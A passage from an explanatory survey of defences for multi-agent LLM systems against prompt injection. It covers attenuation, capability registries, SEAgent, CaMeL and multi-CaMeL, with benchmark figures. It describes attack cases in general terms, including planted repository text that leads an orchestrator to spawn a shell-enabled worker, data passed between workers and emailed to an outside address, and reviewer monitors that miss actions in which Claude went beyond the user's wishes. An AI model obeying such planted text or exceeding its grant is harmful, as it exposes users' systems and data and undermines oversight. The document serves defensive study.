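The orchestrator is in a better position than the worker because its context still contains the user's request and shows which text came from a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described the problem before the study appeared. In auto mode, a second model therefore reviews the task when the orchestrator delegates it, while it is still recognisable as the orchestrator's choice, and can block it. When the worker finishes, the reviewer checks everything the worker did. If it finds a problem, the harness adds a warning to the worker's report but still delivers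 the report.

Anthropic hides tool results from this reviewer so that planted text can't influence it directly. Without those results, the reviewer sometimes can't trace a detail in a command to its source. In *When Context Gets Root*, automatic reviewers that relied on the same labels also failed to stop the attacks.

Automatic review can fail even without an attacker. Anthropic tested its reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and the reviewer let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, which explains its appeal to people tired of approval prompts. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for someone who would otherwise skip every approval, but arguably a step back for someone who reads each request carefully.

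## Limits enforced outside the model

An automatic reviewer is still a model that judges text, so an attacker can write text to mislead it. Bhattarai and Vu argue that every learned filter has this weakness. A model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's file as one stream of text, and nothing in the stream proves where a sentence came from. If a filter learns that genuine instructions have certain features, an attacker can imitate those features. Training makes these attacks succeed less often but can't guarantee that they all fail.

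Databases had a similar problem when programs pasted a visitor's input straight into a database command. Parameterised queries solved it by sending the command and the input separately, so the database doesn't run the input as part of the command. Bhattarai and Vu propose the same separation for agents. In their design, the model proposes an action from a fixed list, ordinary code checks the proposal against a policy, and other code carries it out. The model may still propose something harmful, but persuasive text can't change the result of the check.

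Several defences work this way, and three cases show how much each one covers:

- A user asks only for a summary of the repository, and planted text leads the orchestrator to create a builder with a shell.
- A user asks for the project to be set up, so the builder needs its shell, but planted text adds a command to its work.
- One worker can read private files and another can use the network, and planted text gets the files from one to the other.

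### Attenuation

Under attenuation, the harness compares each spawn call with the parent's own powers and rejects the call if it asks for more. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) states the rule separately for each resource, so a parent that may only read a folder can't create a worker that writes to it. The rule also holds along a chain. If *a* creates *b*₁, which creates *b*₂, and so on, then

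P(*b*ₖ) ⊆ … ⊆ P(*b*₁) ⊆ P(*a*).

For an orchestrator that can only create workers, the authority formula then reduces to Auth(*a*) = P(*a*). An administrator can read the orchestrator's tool list to see which tools any descendant could hold. This doesn't cover calls to existing agents, such as the smart lock agent, because attenuation applies only when an agent is created.

In the repository example, the orchestrator has only the read and spawn tools, so the harness accepts a reader and rejects a builder, however convincing the stranger's text is. If the orchestrator also had write, shell and network access, the harness would accept the builder and the stranger's command would run as before.

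The rule also blocks the installation the user asked for, because no worker can now have a shell. A developer might respond by giving the orchestrator all the builder's tools so it can pass them on. That is worse than the original design, because the orchestrator opens the stranger's files itself and would then have a shell while reading them. Separating having a tool from being allowed to grant it is safer. An operator could use a setting the model can't change to let one orchestrator create one kind of builder, as OpenClaw's exception does.

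*Formal Analysis* describes attenuation as a way to implement the principle of least authority, under which each component gets exactly what it needs. Attenuation sets only the upper limit, so a parent with 20 tools can still pass all 20 to a worker that corrects spelling. *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a benchmark of how well models manage workers, also tests whether the main agent grants less than the limit allows. The main agent chooses a subset of tools for each worker and a list of folders that lie within its own, and the benchmark treats excessive grants as wasteful and unsafe. Because the model makes these choices, planted text can still lead it to grant more, up to the limit.

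### Choosing workers before reading

A harness can also make the orchestrator choose its workers from the user's request alone, before any agent opens a file, and block later changes to that choice. If the user asked for a summary, the orchestrator would choose a reader, and text planted in a file could not add a builder. Planted text could still influence what a builder does when the request itself calls for one, as an installation would.

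Tests on single agents suggest that limits enforced outside the model work but can have serious drawbacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with attacks that adapt to the defence, mainly on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking. Two of the defences, Progent and DRIFT, derive the permitted tool calls from the user's request.

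The researchers sorted the requests by how much each left to outside content. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, a standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where a document determined what the agent should do, as when a user asks it to complete a to-do list. For requests that named the action, the success rates were between 43% and 64%. With Progent and DRIFT, the rate was at most 11% for every group of requests. For many of the open-ended requests, these defences allowed only read-only tools.

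DRIFT reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent, which can revise its policy while the agent works, reduced it by at most 7 points. DRIFT also uses a model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the task, and adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against it from 2.6% to 6.4% with GPT-4o-mini. None of these agents created subagents, but creating one takes a tool call, so the same kind of restriction could apply.

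### The capability registry

Attenuation acts when a worker is created. The registry that Cai and colleagues propose also checks every call the worker makes afterwards. When a worker *b* is spawned, the registry records two sets that cannot change later: the tools φ(*b*) = τ(ρ(*b*)) that belong to its role, and its structural powers κ(*b*), such as creating or stopping other workers. The harness intercepts every call and refuses it unless the requested power is in the relevant set. A worker may stop only its own children.

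The registry applies both attenuation and the role rule, which conflict when an orchestrator without a shell asks for a builder. The harness could refuse the call or register only the tools that both the builder role and the orchestrator have. Refusing is clearer, because a builder without a shell would start the job and fail partway.

Freezing the tool sets prevents a worker from giving itself more tools by editing settings during its run. The role definitions still need protection, as other configuration files do. If a worker turned out to need another tool, its parent would have to start a new worker in a role that includes it.

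In Cai and colleagues' shell attack, the registry would refuse the first command because the worker's role didn't include a shell. The researchers reason through this case and the others but report no measurements of the registry. Their proof that a worker can't exceed φ(*b*) assumes that every action passes through the check. A permitted shell undermines this assumption because one approved call can start a program that stops another worker. A builder would therefore need a sandbox beneath the registry.

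Cai and colleagues propose labelling each part of a parent agent's memory and copying to a child agent only the parts that its role may see. A shared log would record later corrections, and the child would check it before relying on old information. Selective copying would keep unrelated instructions away from an agent that tells jokes. It would help a builder agent less, because text planted in the installation notes is in the part of memory that the builder needs. Cai and colleagues leave accurate labelling to future work.

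### Rules about the path of information

The registry checks whether a worker may use a tool, but not what led to the call. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, a mandatory access control system, to check both. "Mandatory" means that agents can't waive the rules.

While the agents work on a request, SEAgent builds a graph of which users, agents, tools and databases have passed information to which others. Developers label each tool in advance by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and whether its results are private or unverified. Before a tool call runs, ordinary code compares the graph with a list of policies. Each policy describes a path through the graph and the labels along it, and specifies whether SEAgent should allow the call, deny it or ask the user.

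One policy denies a write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity if unverified outside content appears earlier on the path. A second policy denies any tool above low sensitivity if the path leads back to an unverified agent. The second policy stopped the researchers' smart lock attack because nobody had verified the search agent that sent the request.

On AgentDojo, 39.1% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none succeeded against SEAgent. On an extended version of InjecAgent, another benchmark, the unprotected rates ranged from 7% to 80% by type of attack, and SEAgent reduced them all to zero. Both benchmarks use single agents, so the lock case is the only evidence for attacks through other agents.

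Ji and colleagues used API-Bank, a set of tasks that require an agent to make the right tool calls, to measure SEAgent's effect on ordinary work. They ran the tasks once with each conversation condensed into a single request, and once with the original conversations and SEAgent's memory component active. The table shows the share of correct calls without and with SEAgent.

| Tools needed | Condensed requests | Original conversations |
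|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% → 74.7% | 75.8% → 77.8% |
| Two | 79.3% → 71.3% | 74.4% → 50.0% |
| Three or more | 63.4% → 67.9% | 66.7% → 77.8% |

In the original conversations, the average fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, which the researchers call modest, but two-tool tasks lost 24 points. In the condensed version, the policies wrongly blocked only two tasks, both of which had the agent look something up on Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would allow attacks that the policy now blocks. In a test with several agents, SEAgent completed about as many tasks as the baseline or more, but the researchers had turned off the labels and policies, so the test doesn't show how the policies affect task completion.

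The repository example is difficult for SEAgent because it labels tools rather than individual files. If the file-reading tool is labeled "local", the policy on outside content doesn't apply to the stranger's file, and the builder's command runs. If the tool is labeled "external" and "unverified", SEAgent blocks the stranger's command, but also every legitimate installation that follows from reading the instructions. Asking the user would avoid both results but would add another prompt. SEAgent also allows any call that no policy matches, so a forgotten rule can let a dangerous call through, whereas the registry refuses anything it hasn't recorded.

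SEAgent has an advantage when two workers are harmful only together. One of its policies forbids sending email if highly sensitive personal data appears earlier on the path, even when the data has passed through several agents. That policy covers only the email tool, so an operator would need another rule for web requests.

### Four defences in one system

Paul and Nandy added four defences to their group of six financial agents, first one at a time and then together:

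- The harness signs each message between agents and attaches a record of its origin.
- A filter at each agent's boundary checks the form and length of messages and uses a classifier to look for instructions.
- The infrastructure gives each agent only the tools of its role.
- A monitor flags unusual patterns of messages.

The filter's classifier does depend on spotting an attack. The table shows how often attacks still succeeded. The last column is the average over all 14 routes, calculated from the paper's figures for each group.

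| Defence | User's input | Tool output | Messages between agents | Orchestrator | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agents only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Boundary filter | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Monitor | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

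The paper reports 4.2% for all four together, but the weighting that produces its 31.2% baseline gives 3.2%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between defences.

Limiting tools by role has the weakest overall result, yet Paul and Nandy report that it stopped every attempt in their tests to use a tool outside an agent's role. The attacks it did not stop misused permitted tools, leaked data or corrupted results. An average over all attacks therefore understates how well role limits prevent an agent from gaining tools outside its role.

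The result for signed messages is harder to explain. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but an agent that has followed planted text can send a harmful message with a valid signature. Paul and Nandy argue that injected text can't forge a signature, but that argument doesn't address this case. The record of origin may have contributed more to the result than the signatures did, and the paper doesn't separate their effects.

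The researchers also used a fixed set of attacks and models from 2024, and they warn that adaptive attackers may do better. The boundary classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless input. If that rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, a job with 15 harmless messages has a 1 − 0.977¹⁵ ≈ 29% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Labels that follow text through delegation

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, prevents planted text from adding steps to an agent's plan. It builds on Willison's 2023 Dual LLM pattern, which uses two models. In CaMeL, a planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never the tools' results. It writes a short program that specifies which tools to call and in what order. An interpreter runs the program and stores each result in a variable, labelled with its source. If the job requires reading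 untrusted text, for instance to summarise it, the program passes the text to a second model that has no tools. The interpreter can also apply policies to each call, such as refusing to send private data to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that this protection can fail when one CaMeL agent delegates to another. In their test, an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent each had its own CaMeL, all running on GPT-5.2. The user asked to have a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack. Text planted in the database didn't change the plans of the orchestrator or the database agent. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into the task for the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole task as the user's request. That model then added a step to its plan that emailed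 the applicants' details to an outside address.

This is the same rise in rank that workers face in ordinary coding agents, and the researchers call it boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this gap if one of its tools returns untrusted text.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each delegated task into a message and a set of variables. The worker's planning model reads only the message, and the interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. Text from files or databases must therefore be passed in the variables, which keep their labels. The worker's program can still use these variables.

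The researchers tested this on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several workers. Each figure in the table comes from 949 attempted attacks.

| Model | No CaMeL | Separate CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
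| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The difference between 0.2% and zero is about nine attacks out of 4,745, all of them boundary laundering. That is a small sample, and the argument for multi-CaMeL rests more on its design than on these nine attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection, which suggests that the benchmark is too easy for it. The researchers warn against taking this result as evidence of general immunity.

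They measured usefulness on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that an orchestrator divides among four workers. Giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and carrying the labels between agents lowered it by another 3.2. With the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a plan before it received any data, and the program couldn't add a step if a result showed that one was needed. Ma and colleagues likewise found that CaMeL, the most effective of their ten defences overall, reduced task completion the most on four of five models.

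If the repository example used multi-CaMeL, the orchestrator's program would have a reader extract the names of the required libraries and pass them to a builder as a variable. The builder's planning model would then write a program to install whatever is on the list. No planning model would read the instructions in the stranger's file, so a command hidden there couldn't become a step in that program. The drawback is that the program would also leave out any unusual installation step that was legitimate.

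Planted text can also change values within a correct plan. The stranger could add a harmful library to the list. Ji and colleagues' attack on the homeowner got past CaMeL by changing an ID. A policy could reject IDs from unverified messages, but in that attack the user had asked the agent to take the ID from such a message. A shell makes the problem worse, because it may run part of a value as another command. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests without such policies, so their figures don't show how well policies protect values or how many more tasks the agent would fail with them in place.

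Untrusted data can also determine which existing branch of the program runs. If the plan is to create a builder whenever the project needs compiling, whoever wrote the data can trigger that branch by claiming that compiling is needed. The current interpreter may lose a label when a value depends on untrusted data only through such a condition, and multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw. Multi-CaMeL's guarantee also covers only hierarchies where each worker has a single parent, so agents that message one another freely would need a different protocol.

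### Readers without tools

CaMeL's second model is a worker that contains untrusted text, and developers can use the same idea without a planning program. The harness gives the text of one file to a worker that has no tools and accepts its answer only in a fixed form, such as a number, a yes or no, or names from an approved list. Instructions injected into the file may mislead the worker, but it can't carry them out, and the orchestrator never receives the file's text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, proposed such protections for single agents. Paul and Nandy point out that its patterns don't address the trust one agent places in another's output.

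Restricting the worker's answers to a fixed form matters as much as withholding tools from it. A worker that returns free text can repeat the planted instruction to the orchestrator. If the harness accepts only one of eight answers, an attacker can control at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of what the orchestrator receives, which might be enough to make it choose the wrong installer but not to supply a command.

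The reader in the repository example doesn't qualify, because it reports in free text and its tool could open other files. A developer could restrict it to returning library names on the company's approved list. This would work for most ordinary projects but fail for one that needs a new library, until a person added it to the list. If the user wants a summary of the project, it has to be prose, which can't fit a fixed form. The harness could show that summary to the user without adding it to the orchestrator's context.

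### The defences against the three cases

The table compares what each defence does in the three cases and when a confirmation is missing. A missing confirmation was the fault that let CodeWhale's workers run commands unseen.

| Defence | Shell wrongly granted | Shell rightly granted but misused | Two workers harmful together | Missing confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attenuation | Stops it if the parent has no shell | No effect | Stops it only if the parent lacks one of the tools | Helps if workers must also keep the parent's restrictions |
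| Workers chosen before reading | Stops it if the request doesn't call for a shell | No effect | Helps if someone checks the combination first | No effect |
| Capability registry | Stops tools outside the role or beyond the parent's | No effect | Little effect, since it checks each call alone | No effect unless it also records approvals |
| SEAgent | Stops the harmful call if the labels are right | Same, but may block genuine commands | Stops it if a policy covers the path | A policy can require the harness to ask |
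| Paul and Nandy's four defences | Role limits stop it | Filter and monitor make it less likely | Monitor may notice it | No effect |
| Multi-CaMeL | Stops text from adding a spawn call | Stops added steps but not altered values | Needs a policy on private data | No effect |
| Reader without tools | Stops instructions from reaching the orchestrator | Leaves only what the fixed form can carry | Helps if no worker with private files reads untrusted text | No effect |

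Limits on tools work best when the user's task doesn't need the dangerous tool. If a builder agent needs a shell, the system must either control the text that reaches the agent or run the shell in a sandbox and require a separate confirmation.

Giving each of the two workers fewer tools doesn't help if the orchestrator passes the data between them. A rule about private data can block the transfer at the network call, but only if a model's summary of a private file is still labelled private. CaMeL's interpreter keeps the label by treating the summary as derived from the file, however the model words it.

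### The objection from flexibility

One objection to defining each worker in advance is that people use orchestrators because they can't predict every step of a job. An installation may turn out to need a database, or a failed test may call for a tool that nobody thought of. If a person must define every worker beforehand, the system starts to resemble an ordinary script. Developers may also respond to frequent failures by defining one role with every tool, which makes the limits useless. The tasks CaMeL lost support this objection.

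Limits enforced outside the model are hardest to set when the user leaves the choice of actions to a document. Someone who tells an agent to complete a to-do list wants text in the list to direct the agent's actions, which is also what an attacker wants. Code that checks only the request can't distinguish a genuine item from a planted one, so any firm limit will either block some genuine items or let some planted ones through.

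Most delegation needs less freedom than that, and a harness can restrict dangerous tools while leaving the rest to the model. Suppose there are 20 tools, and three of them (a shell, network access and write access) require a decision outside the model. The orchestrator can still choose any of the 2¹⁷ = 131,072 combinations of the other 17. It can also divide the task as it likes, run workers in parallel and choose a different model for each. If a worker needs a restricted tool, the harness can prompt the user to approve a new worker with stated limits.

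The measured losses also vary widely. Progent loses at most 7 points, far fewer than the 25 that DRIFT loses on Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models lose less under multi-CaMeL than weaker ones. A company whose agents answer routine requests might accept such losses, but a researcher exploring unfamiliar code might prefer a disposable container in which the agent can use any tool but can't reach anything valuable.

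### Limits in products by late 2026

Several coding agents had adopted fixed tool sets by late 2026. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found that OpenCode lets the model choose among specialised workers while the harness enforces limits on each worker's tools. The "explore" worker's settings deny it the ordinary writing tools by default, but it still has a shell. In Codex's command-line version, the harness removes the tools for managing workers once an agent reaches the maximum depth. This prevents further delegation but doesn't restrict what else the agent can do.

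Kimi-Code also supports different tool lists for different workers. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, configured it so that no worker could create others or declare the whole task finished, but this doesn't show what Kimi-Code does by default. By October, OpenClaw had made attenuation the default, though an operator can grant exceptions.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises making a reviewer subagent read-only through its list of allowed tools, because a permissive session can override the subagent's own permission mode. It also warns that Claude Code silently ignores misspelled fields in a subagent's definition. A subagent without a tool list receives nearly all of the main conversation's tools, so misspelling that field's name could remove the restriction. A harness would avoid this if it did not start subagents whose definitions contain unknown fields.

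Fewer products had adopted labels that follow text. In August 2026, the six coding agents in *When Context Gets Root* still presented delegated tasks as user messages. A worker in any of these products could therefore have a carefully chosen tool list and still treat the stranger's instruction as the user's. If the list leaves out the shell, the worker can't run the command, even when it attributes the command to the user.
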